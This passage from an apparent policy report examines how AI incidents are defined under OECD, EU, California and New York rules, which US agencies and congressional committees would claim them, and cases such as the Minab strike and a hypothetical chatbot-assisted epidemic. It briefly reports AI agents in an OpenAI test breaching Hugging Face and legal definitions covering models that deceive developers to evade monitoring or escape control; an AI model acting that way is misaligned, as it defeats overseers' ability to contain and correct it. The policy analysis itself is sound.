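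Members of both parties doubted the figure, and Duckworth complained that the request was a page-and-a-half letter. Still, the Senate subcommittee called its hearing *Preventing the Next Ground Stop* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026), with a subtitle about modernising air traffic control, and heard only from Duffy. The senators disputed his price and his management more than his view that the country needed a new system, and within three weeks AI had disappeared from the official account.

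### The other outages of November

Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) also had outages that month, in the same week as the ground stop or the next. The government and the companies said there was no sign that the failures were connected or that attackers had caused them. Some people suggested the failures were linked because AI tools were finding security flaws so quickly that hurried repairs were breaking systems.

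The theory had a recent precedent, in which AI was a background condition of the disruptions. On 21 October, organisations around the world rushed to fix flaws that researchers' AI systems had helped to find in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?* reports that the repairs affected banks, airlines and government services.

The evidence is good for only one of the November outages. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had not restarted after the PHP repairs and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency itself mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026). The two statements are compatible, but Clayton's reflects better on the agency because it presents the outage as a result of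 being careful.

Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun to install in the summer, months before the PHP alert, and said that AI agents had not caused the failure. It did not say what the fix was for, so it could have been for an earlier flaw that AI had found. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. The FAA needed the router because a telephone line was due to go out of service, not for a security repair. The first attempt to install it fell on the same day as the PHP emergency, but nothing suggests a connection.

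Senator Mark Warner called the outages a reminder that AI was moving faster than people's ability to manage it, and said there was good reason to think they were side effects of making systems safer. That explanation may be true in general and in the NSA's case, but no one has established that it accounts for the whole month. It would also be hard to disprove, since almost any failed update could be a hurried one. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) added a real cyberattack, on an unclassified CIA system, to its account of the outages when it was revised on 25 November.

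### Who spoke and who held the evidence

| Account | Who offered it, and when | Who held the evidence | Whom it suited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minab: Iran may have fired the missile | Trump, 9 March | The American military | The administration |
| Minab: AI chose the school | Critics, within days | The American military | Opponents of military AI |
| Minab: people kept bad data | Unnamed officials, 11 March | The American military | Palantir and Anthropic |
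| Minab: bad data, haste, staff cuts and too much trust in AI | Unnamed officials, September | The American military | Hegseth's critics |
| Ground stop: the AI tool failed | Journalists and the public, the same day | The FAA and the tool's maker | Critics of the FAA's use of AI |
| Ground stop: the network was too old | Duffy, the same evening | The FAA and L3Harris | Duffy, who wanted a new one |
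| Ground stop: two types of router were incompatible | L3Harris, 30 November | The FAA, L3Harris and the router's maker | L3Harris |
| Ground stop: the contractor installed the router badly | Bedford and Duffy, 1 and 2 December | The FAA and L3Harris | The FAA |

An account can be true even if it suits somebody, so the third column is more useful for judging which account to believe. After the ground stop, the FAA, L3Harris and the router's maker had conflicting interests, and each had some of the evidence. Two committees questioned officials in public within three weeks, and anyone who distorted the facts could expect a rival to object. After the Minab strike, the institution under suspicion held almost all the evidence.

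### Whether AI gets too much blame or too little

Officials in both cases did little to excuse themselves by blaming AI, something many critics worry they will do. Duffy said within hours that SMART was not at fault, and the officials who spoke about Minab in March blamed people. They probably had reasons besides honesty, since blaming a tool invites questions about who bought it. The Pentagon had made Maven central to its operations, and the FAA had just extended SMART to the whole country.

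The charge of "over-reliance" on Maven is not much of an excuse either, because it faults the people who relied on it. Trump did use AI as an excuse in another way, according to The UnPopulist's *The Pentagon Under the 'Most Transparent' Administration Is Sitting on Its Report* (2026). By July he was suggesting that images of the attack on the school might be "AI generated". He could cast doubt on whether the evidence was real in this way even if no AI system had been involved.

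The opposite worry is that people dismiss AI's part too soon, and Minab gives it more support. Albergotti's headline implied that either humans or AI could be responsible, but not both, and six months later the officials' account included both. Early reports had found a real human error, which made it easy to look no further. Old data and too much trust in software are compatible explanations, because the software passed on the error that people had failed to correct. In the case of the ground stop, no later finding has contradicted the quick dismissal of AI's part.

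Two cases are too few to show which mistake is more common, but they suggest that a denial deserves more trust when several parties can check it, and that a government is less likely to blame an AI system it has chosen. In the hypothetical epidemic, the state did not buy the attackers' chatbot, so a minister responsible for the missed laboratory inspections could blame it freely, while the developer would have good reason to point to the inspections. The government would hold the inspection files and the developer the chat records, so each could embarrass the other, and the public might learn more than it has about Minab.

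## Legal definitions of an AI incident and the agencies they bring in

The public could take months to settle on a name for the epidemic. Much sooner than that, the developer's lawyers would need to decide whether the company must report it to a government as an "incident", and the editors of public registers would need to decide whether to list it. The written definitions they would use differ enough that an event can count as an incident under some and not others.

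### How an AI system has to be involved

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has the broadest official definition. As quoted in the European Commission's (2025) draft guidelines on incident reporting, it defines an AI incident as an event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" a listed harm, such as injury to people or disruption of critical infrastructure. The OECD also defines an "AI disaster" as a serious AI incident that disrupts a community or a society and may exceed its capacity to cope (*AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*). The AI system need not be the main cause, so the hypothetical epidemic would probably qualify. But the definition has no legal force, and nobody has to report anything to the OECD.

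The EU's AI Act also uses the phrase "serious incident". According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance*, the term covers any incident that directly or indirectly results in at least one death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws on fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

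Under the draft guidelines, an incident counts as a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. That wording could be decisive in a case where AI only saved time. If the chatbot brought the attack forward by three months, the attackers might have started an epidemic anyway, but it would have come later and killed other people. This particular epidemic would not have happened without the chatbot.

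California's law on advanced AI models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. An online archived copy, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to mass casualties or very large losses. The developer must report harm that results from such a risk.

"Materially contribute" is probably stricter than "indirectly leads to" when the contribution is trivial, but it may be looser when another cause would have been enough to produce the harm. California's legislature did not define the phrase. Suppose a trained acquaintance would have given the attackers the same help on the same day if the chatbot had not. The harm would have happened without the chatbot, so the incident would fail the European draft's test. A Californian court could still find that the chatbot materially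 contributed, because the attackers relied on it.

Developers could also argue over the word "foreseeable." A company whose tests had found that its model barely helped novices could say that nobody foresaw the risk, so the deaths did not result from a catastrophic risk in the legal sense.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with almost the same definitions. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final text, adds that nothing in the act prevents a large developer from asserting that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible. For the epidemic, the developer could name the attackers and the laboratory's inspectors. A developer can therefore report an incident without accepting blame for it, although the clause does not establish that anyone else is responsible.

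The AI Incident Database, a public register that anyone can contribute to, has the least demanding test. Its editors accept an alleged harm or near-harm in which an AI system is "implicated", so a news report from the first day of a catastrophe can be enough.

### How large the harm must be

In California and New York, a catastrophic risk has to involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

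- It gave "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carried out a cyberattack or did something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evaded the control of its developer or user.

The shooting at Tumbler Ridge happened six weeks after California's SB 53 took effect. It killed eight people and injured 27, too few to reach the law's threshold, and nothing ChatGPT is accused of fits its list. SB 53 therefore did not require OpenAI to report the shooting, whatever its staff knew about the killer's account. In Europe, one death would have been enough, and the dispute would have been over whether ChatGPT caused it.

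Both states recognise other "critical safety incidents". These include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or loss of control of a model, if someone dies or is injured as a result. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring in a way that increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is harmed, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour. The Hugging Face intrusion killed nobody and caused far less than $1 billion of known damage, so it could qualify only as a case of deception. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests may not apply, but lawyers could argue over whether the agents' conduct met the rest of the definition.

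The laws also cover different models. The state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, whereas the European rules presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 poses "systemic risk". A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would normally fall under the European rules but not California's, even if it had contributed to thousands of deaths.

California has two definitions of "critical safety incident". The one for employees who report dangers, in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, also covers smaller models and property damage after a theft of weights, so an employee could be protected for reporting an event that the company had no duty to report. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* still considers the law's threshold for catastrophic risk too high and too hard to prove, and raises the question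 of whether it would apply to human error.

### Public information and lawful federal activity

Californian legislators excluded some risks from the definition, and New York copied the exclusions. One covers information from a model that the public can already get "in a substantially similar form" from a source "other than a foundation model". Amendments added this exclusion to the bill, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The exclusion resembles OpenAI's defence in the Florida cases, that ChatGPT had only repeated facts anyone could find.

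For the epidemic, much would depend on the phrase "substantially similar form". The developer would describe the conversations as a series of published facts, and its critics would call them advice on a particular experiment. Textbooks cover how to grow cells but not why these four people's cells died in the fifth month, so the critics have the better argument if the chatbot diagnosed the failure from the attackers' own account of it.

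Because of the words "other than a foundation model", a developer cannot rely on the exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot would have given the same answer, which is the kind of comparison Reflection made between Beam and Kimi K3. But the exclusion applies no matter how much time the information saved. In California, the information that sped up the GAO's test plans would not count if it was already on the internet.

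The other important exclusion is for "lawful activity of the federal government". Tech Policy Press objects that lawful activities can still endanger people, as atomic bomb tests in Nevada did. State officials are also badly placed to judge whether a federal activity was lawful. United Nations investigators and the White House disagree about whether the Minab strike was a war crime, and a Californian emergency official would have to take a side to decide whether the exclusion applied.

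A third exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. It adds little, since the definition already requires a material contribution.

### The epidemic under each definition

The table assumes that the attackers used a large hosted model sold in both Europe and the United States.

| Definition | Would the epidemic count? | Likeliest objection | Deadline for a report |
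|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Yes, probably as an "AI disaster" | The chatbot made no difference | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Probably not | A general chatbot is not a high-risk system | None, if the objection succeeds |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Probably | The attackers would have succeeded anyway | 10 days |
| California, SB 53 | Probably | The information was public, or the help was not expert-level | 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent |
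| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | Probably | The same as in California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent |
| AI Incident Database | Yes, once somebody alleges it publicly | The allegation is false | None |

The two European rows share a definition but have different procedures. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* explains that the Commission's draft guidelines apply only to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their providers report to national authorities, although most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 or later. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to inform the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them.

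A voluntary code of practice sets the deadlines for model providers to report serious incidents. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, lists two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Reasonable suspicion that the model caused a death is enough to require a report, which the provider then has to update every four weeks.

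In practice, a report could come long after the incident, because these deadlines run from what the developer knows. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or has facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. In the hypothetical, the police find the conversations months after the release. Unless the developer had searched its own records first, no deadline would have started while the world was calling the event a pandemic. If the attackers had downloaded the model, the developer might never learn enough to report.

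The state laws also would not have required a warning beforehand, because deaths caused by a weapon count as a critical safety incident only once the harm has occurred. If a developer had noticed four customers trying to make a pathogen, these provisions would not have required it to call the police, though it would have had every moral reason to do so.

Developers are also the first to judge whether an event counts, and they have reason to read the definitions narrowly. Both states cap the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, and New York allows up to $3 million for later ones. If tens of thousands of people died, admitting that the event counts could cost a company far more in lawsuits. Members of the public can also file reports, but they don't have the chat records.

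An official report might not change what people call the event either. Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws and publish only anonymised annual summaries. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027 and New York's a year later. Officials may pass a report to other agencies, so the report could lead to an investigation without the public knowing that the developer had filed it.

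The laws may not last. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes both as likely targets of President Trump's order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

### The Minab strike in the database

The AI Incident Database lists the strike on the school in Minab as Incident 1492. The entry's title describes Maven as "purportedly" AI-enabled and "reportedly" implicated in the strike. The entry rests on two news articles, the Washington Post's March report and a Guardian article whose headline suggests that AI got the blame for something more worrying.

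Further down, the entry is no longer cautious. Software has classified it using a list of AI risks from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, giving the main cause as "AI" and the type of problem as "lack of capability or robustness". Officials have since said that the record of the site was out of date before Maven received it. A researcher who sorted the database by cause would therefore find a stronger claim about the strike than the title makes or the evidence supports.

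The strike would probably also count under the OECD's definition, since the military used an AI system to prepare the target list and that use may have led indirectly to the deaths. It would not count under the EU's AI Act, which exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. It would probably not count in California or New York either, even without the exclusion for lawful federal activity. Far more than 50 people died, but humans approved the strike, and Maven neither evaded control nor helped make one of the listed weapons.

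None of these answers settles how much Maven contributed. Given the same evidence, someone counting AI disasters from the database would include Minab, but someone counting reports to a state regulator would not.

### Which American agency takes charge

In the United States, an agency's role usually depends on the kind of harm, whether or not AI contributed to it.

| What has happened | Agency | Source of its role | What it would want to know about the AI system |
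|---|---|---|---|
| A terrorist attack | FBI | Federal terrorism law and Justice Department rules | What the conversations reveal about the suspects |
| A disease outbreak | Department of Health and Human Services | Public Health Service Act | Little, unless it helps to identify the pathogen |
| A cyberattack | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), with the FBI | Homeland Security Act and a 2016 presidential directive | How the intruder got in, and who else is exposed |
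| An American military strike | The Pentagon | The defence secretary's statutory authority over the armed forces | Whether staff followed procedure |
| A civil aviation accident | National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) | Title 49 of the US Code | Whether the system helped to cause the accident |
| Unfair or deceptive business conduct | Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general | FTC Act and state consumer laws | What the company promised and which precautions it took |
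| A question about a model's abilities | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department | A decision of the commerce secretary | What the model can do |

Most of these roles are set by statute, so only Congress can remove them. The roles for cyberattacks are less secure because they come from the 2016 directive, which a president can replace at any time. It made the FBI the lead for pursuing attackers and gave CISA's predecessor the job of helping victims. The Commerce Department's centre is weaker still. The commerce secretary renamed and refocused it in 2025, and it tests models under voluntary agreements, with no power to demand a company's records.

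That centre is no longer the only agency involved. In June 2026 Trump ordered a scheme in which developers may give the government new models up to 30 days before other partners, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The National Security Agency will use a secret benchmark to decide which models are advanced enough to qualify, heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* reports. Testing a model before release can show what it is able to do, but it can't show what the model later told four people over eight months.

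#### How the first agency shapes the finding

On 17 July 1996 a Boeing 747, TWA flight 800, exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people on board. Because investigators suspected a bomb or a missile, the FBI ran a criminal investigation alongside the NTSB's and took charge of interviewing witnesses. After 16 months it announced that it had found no evidence of a crime. In 2000 the NTSB concluded that fuel vapour had exploded in a tank, most likely after a short circuit.

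That year Congress clarified when the FBI takes priority over the NTSB in investigating an aircraft accident. The NTSB's investigation normally has priority over any other agency's. The FBI takes priority if the attorney general, after consulting the NTSB's chair, finds signs that somebody may have caused the accident deliberately, even if nobody has established the cause yet.

Under this rule, an AI system's part in a crash may get its most careful official study when no human meant any harm. If nobody intended the crash, specialists whose job is to find causes will examine the software. But if a terrorist uses the same system to bring down an aircraft, detectives take over, and the software may become a minor part of the prosecution's case.

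The NTSB's report on the 2018 Uber crash in Arizona shows how an investigation can put several causes on the official record, even if readers later reduce them to a headline about the driver. The board found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. The contributing factors were Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of its drivers, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

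The health department, which leads the federal medical response, and state officials would handle the epidemic first, interviewing patients and studying samples. Once they suspected intent, the FBI would open a criminal investigation and could get a warrant for the developer's records. The FBI would have the best chance of any agency of reading the conversations.

But the FBI would have little reason to find out whether the attackers could have succeeded without the chatbot. Prosecutors would need to prove that the four people knowingly used a biological weapon, not whether they got their knowledge from a chatbot, a textbook or a friend. An estimate of how much difference the chatbot made might only help the defence argue for a lighter sentence. The FBI would also keep much of its evidence confidential until the trial.

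After a military strike, the first agency involved is also the one under suspicion. The Pentagon has its own inspector general, but the defence secretary can stop an investigation that requires access to sensitive operational plans if he judges this necessary for national security. He must explain the decision to Congress.

#### Investigating the company

The FTC would approach the epidemic through the developer's conduct. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) describes the inquiry as industry-wide. According to *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, the agency is looking for unfair and deceptive practices and will probably consider harm from AI systems that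 escape control. It took early steps in the investigation before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, and it plans to demand information and seek testimony from executives.

These powers are useful because they let the FTC compel a company to hand over documents without first identifying a criminal. Its legal standard fits the epidemic less well. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury, they cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. Most of the dead would never have used the chatbot, so the commission's lawyers might find it easier to prove that the developer had misled its customers about its safeguards. They could win that case without proving that the chatbot made any difference to the attackers.

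The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has said that when somebody tells a tool to do something and it does it, people do not ask what to do about the tool. The New York Times presents this causal story as support for holding AI companies liable. It could equally support blaming the user who gave the instruction. In the epidemic, the users are the four attackers.

State attorneys general can investigate under their own consumer laws, as Florida's did after the university shooting. In California and New York, they can also sue a developer that fails to report an incident. California's incident reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, which prepares for wildfires and earthquakes. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this office lacks clear powers to make companies change their behaviour. New York's reports go to its Department of Financial Services, which has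 regulated banks' cybersecurity for almost a decade and can write detailed rules, including on what developers must disclose after an incident.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI, which might have seemed the natural body to sort out these overlapping claims. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Ferguson, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office. In the post reproduced by Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), Trump told it to coordinate the government's efforts to keep America in the lead and protect Americans' interests.

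The Super Intelligence Force will review how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other AI incidents, and recommend better ways to respond under existing law, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. This assignment bears directly on hybrid catastrophes. The force has 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and benefits and on what the government's role should be.

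A presidential announcement cannot give the force power to demand a company's records. To investigate an incident, rather than review how agencies hear of incidents, it would have to rely on agencies that already have that power, such as Ferguson's FTC. The leaders Trump named include nobody from the FBI, the health department, CISA or the NTSB, the agencies that would handle most of the disasters in the table.

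The leaders' priorities could also affect how they described an event. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", as quoted in AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). KIOS's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that in an earlier interview he called the technology a national security issue and rejected a pause in its development. An official with these views might sincerely conclude that the epidemic was a terrorist attack that called for better American AI, but he would also be judging an industry he had promised to keep ahead.

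### Whether anyone has to establish AI's part

The EU's AI Office comes closest to having the necessary powers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able, through the Office, to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and order a provider to restrict or withdraw one. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that sign the code of practice must also describe their model's involvement in a serious incident and analyse the root cause.

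The code makes the developer responsible for establishing what part AI played. The AI Office can check the developer's answer to decide whether the company followed the AI Act, but it has no mandate to compare the chatbot's role with that of a missed laboratory inspection. It has authority over an American company only if that company offers its model in Europe.

No American agency has both the duty and the power to investigate an event like the epidemic. The NTSB has both, but only for transport. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of officials and industry experts, began studying major cyber intrusions for the Department of Homeland Security in 2022, but it could not compel anyone to testify. The department dismissed its members in January 2025.

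Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that part of the problem is that AI harms cross the categories governments use. For example, a cyberattack might disable safety systems in a biological laboratory, giving both cyber and health officials a claim to jurisdiction. He contrasts this with nuclear accidents, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency provides a standard vocabulary, and with outbreaks, which governments must report to the World Health Organization within set times. He proposes a public registry where developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would file plans in advance for specified disasters.

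Such a registry could settle who contacts whom on the first day, and it might keep the health department from learning only months later that a developer held relevant records. It would not by itself give anyone the right to read those records or the job of deciding what they prove. After an epidemic, the president or Congress would have to assign that job to an existing agency or a new commission. By then, the health department and the FBI would have spent months collecting evidence to answer other questions.

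## Which congressional committees would claim the event

Congress could investigate what the chatbot had told the attackers without waiting for an agency to do so. Its committees can hold hearings, and many of their chairs can issue subpoenas, which are orders to testify or hand over documents. But each chamber divides its work among about 20 committees, and several could reasonably claim jurisdiction over a pandemic that terrorists had started with a chatbot's help.

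### Images, venues and turf

E. E. Schattschneider, in *The Semisovereign People* (1960), compared a political conflict to a street fight whose outcome depends on what the bystanders do. The losing side tries to draw more people in, and the winning side tries to keep them out. After the epidemic, a developer with friends on one committee would want only that committee to handle the matter, while the victims' families would look for other committees to take it up.

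In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explained how a dispute spreads. Every issue has a policy image, the mixture of facts and feelings through which people understand it. When the image changes, officials in a new venue can argue that the issue belongs to them. Their hearings and rulings then reinforce the new image, which draws in officials from still more venues.

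Nuclear power was one of their main examples. In 1946 Congress gave jurisdiction over it to a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which could both write legislation and oversee the industry, and whose members mostly wanted the industry to grow. Most people then associated reactors with progress and cheap electricity. By the early 1970s critics had drawn attention to accidents and waste, and had found allies in the courts, the states and other congressional committees. Congress abolished the joint committee in 1977, two years before the industry's best-known accident, at Three Mile Island.

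David King's *Turf Wars* (1997) describes how a committee acquires a new subject. Congress seldom rewrites the formal list of each committee's subjects, and when it does, it mostly records changes that have already happened. Between rewrites, committees gain jurisdiction case by case, much as judges develop the common law. A chair holds hearings on a subject that no committee clearly controls and hires staff who understand it. A member then writes a bill that ties the subject to something the committee already controls. The parliamentarian, a non-partisan official who advises on procedure, sends the bill to that committee, and later bills on the subject tend to go there too.

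Biotechnology went through this process before AI did. Adam Sheingate's *Structure and Opportunity* (2006) uses its history in Congress to study how committee jurisdictions affect which new issues legislators take up. Sheingate argued that the boundaries between committees create openings as well as limits. Biotechnology offered many openings because, like AI, it is a technique with uses in several fields. In 1977 health and science committees held hearings on whether experiments that combined genes from different organisms were safe, but none of the bills to regulate the research became law. In the 1980s companies wanted to release modified organisms, which made biotechnology a farming and environmental issue too. In 1986 the Reagan administration divided biotechnology products among the agencies that already regulated drugs, crops and pesticides, and Congress never created a biotechnology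 committee.

The history of biotechnology gives some reason to expect that jurisdiction over AI will also stay divided by use. But biotechnology never had a disaster that killed thousands of people, so it is a weak guide to what Congress would do after one.

### How a bill reaches a committee

Nobody refers a catastrophe to a committee. Several committees can hold hearings on the same event, each on the part that interests it. Bills are different, because a committee that receives one can rewrite it or let it die. In the House of Representatives, the process has four steps:

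1. A member introduces a bill, and the parliamentarian's staff compare it with Rule X, which lists each committee's subjects, and with earlier referrals.
2. Acting for the Speaker, the parliamentarian sends it to the committee with the strongest claim, which becomes the primary committee.
3. Other committees receive the parts that fall under their own subjects, and the Speaker can give them a deadline.
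4. If the primary committee adds new material, the Speaker can send the bill to further committees before the House votes.

Committee chairs often agree to waive review of a bill so that it can move faster. They then exchange letters confirming that the waiver does not weaken their committee's claim to the subject, which suggests that they take precedent as seriously as King thought.

The Senate normally sends a whole bill to the one committee that covers the subject that "predominates" in it. Sending it to two usually requires every senator's consent. A senator whose committee doesn't get the bill has other options, because the majority leader can bring a bill to the floor without a committee's approval and senators can often add unrelated amendments there.

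Recent AI measures have gone to different Senate committees. PolicySoup's *S. 2604 (119th)* lists the Armed Services Committee for a bill that would require the defence secretary to set up a steering committee on artificial general intelligence. A bill for a national AI research resource went to the Commerce Committee (PolicySoup's *S. 4441 (119th)*), and a resolution on keeping America's lead in AI went to Foreign Relations (Congress Docket's *S.Res. 490*). The Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, which also oversees the civil service, reported the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Leadership Training Act*, listed by GovInfo. All four measures concern AI, but the parliamentarian had to consider who would carry out each one and for what purpose.

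A sponsor can therefore word a bill so that it goes to the committee they prefer. Suppose that after the epidemic a legislator wants to require AI developers to block requests for help growing dangerous viruses. The rule could be written in at least five ways.

| How the sponsor writes the rule | Likely Senate committee | Likely House committee |
|---|---|---|
| A federal crime of knowingly providing such help | Judiciary | Judiciary |
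| A consumer protection rule that the FTC enforces | Commerce | Energy and Commerce |
| A public health rule that the health department enforces | Health, Education, Labor and Pensions | Energy and Commerce |
| A security standard that the Department of Homeland Security enforces | Homeland Security | Homeland Security |
| A condition for selling AI to the Pentagon | Armed Services | Armed Services |

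A developer would have to build much the same safeguard under each draft. But each draft would go to a different committee chair, with different experts on the staff, and the sponsor would probably avoid a draft that went to a hostile chair.

### The epidemic under three labels

While people still called the epidemic a pandemic, the Senate health committee and the House Energy and Commerce Committee would hold the first hearings, on hospitals and vaccines, and the Appropriations committees would fund the response. None of them would have an obvious reason to ask an AI company for anything.

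That could change quickly once the police disclosed the chat records, because Bernie Sanders will probably chair the health committee from January, according to *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. Sanders has already proposed a pause on advanced AI, and he could summon the developer while people still called the event a pandemic.

If people called it a terrorist attack, the Judiciary committees would have a strong claim, since they oversee the FBI and write criminal law. The Intelligence committees would ask whether the security services had missed a warning, and the Homeland Security committees would ask how to prevent another attack. The Senate's Homeland Security Committee could also base a claim on the stolen starting material, since it already receives the government's annual report on thefts, losses and releases of dangerous pathogens,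 according to a Congressional Record entry on GovInfo (2026). The report that arrived in 2026 covered 2023, so it would have given little warning.

Calling the event an AI disaster would strengthen the claims of Senate Commerce and House Energy and Commerce, which write rules for companies. The House Science Committee could claim the testing of models, and the Judiciary committees could claim the question of whether victims can sue. Armed Services would have little to do with the epidemic, though it would be the natural committee for the strike on the school in Minab.

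The choice of label probably matters more in the Senate than in the House. House Energy and Commerce has a good claim to both a pandemic and an AI disaster, so its chair could keep jurisdiction under either label. In the Senate, a different committee has the stronger claim under each label. Homeland Security could try to investigate the stolen pathogen, the attackers and the chatbot together, but Commerce would still expect to receive a bill that regulated developers.

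A committee's questions can change even when everyone agrees on what to call the event. Everyone called COVID-19 a pandemic throughout the life of the House select subcommittee on it, which was always part of the Oversight Committee. House Democrats set up the subcommittee in April 2020 and concentrated on the Trump administration's response and relief spending. After Republicans won the House, they changed its mandate in 2023 and used it largely to investigate where the virus had come from.

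### What happened after 11 September

The attacks of 11 September 2001 are a useful test of whether an event's name decides which committees deal with it, because people agreed almost at once that the attacks were terrorism. If the name does decide, the Judiciary and Intelligence committees should have dominated, and they did lead much of the work. The House Judiciary Committee handled most of the Patriot Act, and the two Intelligence committees ran a joint inquiry into what the security services had missed.

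But other committees also wrote laws, depending on the remedy. The transport committees wrote the law that put federal screeners in airports. After the anthrax letters, leading members of House Energy and Commerce and the Senate health committee wrote the 2002 law on laboratory registration, although the Patriot Act had already dealt with the same biological agents through criminal law. Congress therefore treated the anthrax attack as both a crime and a laboratory safety problem.

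The attacks also made "homeland security" a new policy subject. In June 2002 the House created a temporary select committee, led by the majority leader, to combine the standing committees' recommendations for a new department into one bill. In November Congress passed the final version, which merged all or part of 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security.

In 2004 the 9/11 Commission, an independent inquiry set up by Congress, found that leaders of the Department of Homeland Security appeared before 88 committees and subcommittees. It recommended that each chamber have one main committee to oversee the department. The Senate gave the job to its Governmental Affairs Committee that autumn, and the House made its own homeland security committee permanent in January 2005.

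Neither chamber gave its new committee full jurisdiction over the Department of Homeland Security. In the Senate, Commerce kept airport security and the Coast Guard, while Judiciary kept immigration. Later counts put the number of panels overseeing the department above 88. The House did not pass a bill to reauthorise the whole department until 2017, and that bill died in the Senate.

Congress can evidently act fast after a catastrophe if party leaders give one temporary committee a specific task and a deadline. Taking subjects away from existing committees is much harder, even when an official inquiry recommends it after almost 3,000 deaths. The comparison with AI is imperfect because homeland security had a single department for a committee to oversee, and AI does not.

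### OpenAI's correspondents in Congress

OpenAI has had letters from several committees, often about different problems. In September 2025 Senator Josh Hawley, who led a Judiciary subcommittee on crime, demanded documents about ChatGPT's risks to children (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed Over Risks to Teen Safety After Senate Testimony*, 2025). Twelve days later the chair of the Senate health committee, Cassidy (2025), wrote to the company about teenagers who had killed themselves after using AI platforms. In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) told Altman that it was investigating conflicts of interest when non-profits invest in start-ups.

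More committees responded to the Hugging Face intrusion. On 31 July Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, asked for a briefing and agreed on the questions. In their letter (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026), they treat the event mainly as a failure to contain and monitor a test. They also worry that models' safeguards can stop defenders from using the models to investigate an attack.

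Hawley opened an inquiry into the same incident in September, this time as chair of a Homeland Security subcommittee on disaster management. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he sent Altman 16 questions and asked for documents. He called OpenAI's decision to continue "reckless" and linked the intrusion to AI researchers' warnings about human extinction. He also asked who is liable when AI "goes rogue", according to CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*. In Stone's terms, the causal story in the House letter is about inadequate controls, while Hawley's is about negligence and the prospect of much worse incidents.

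Hawley's two inquiries illustrate King's argument. Within a year, he investigated the same company through subcommittees of two different committees, first under the label of child safety and then under disaster management. Neither label was false; the subjects Congress had assigned to his subcommittees were broad enough for him to pursue a company that already interested him.

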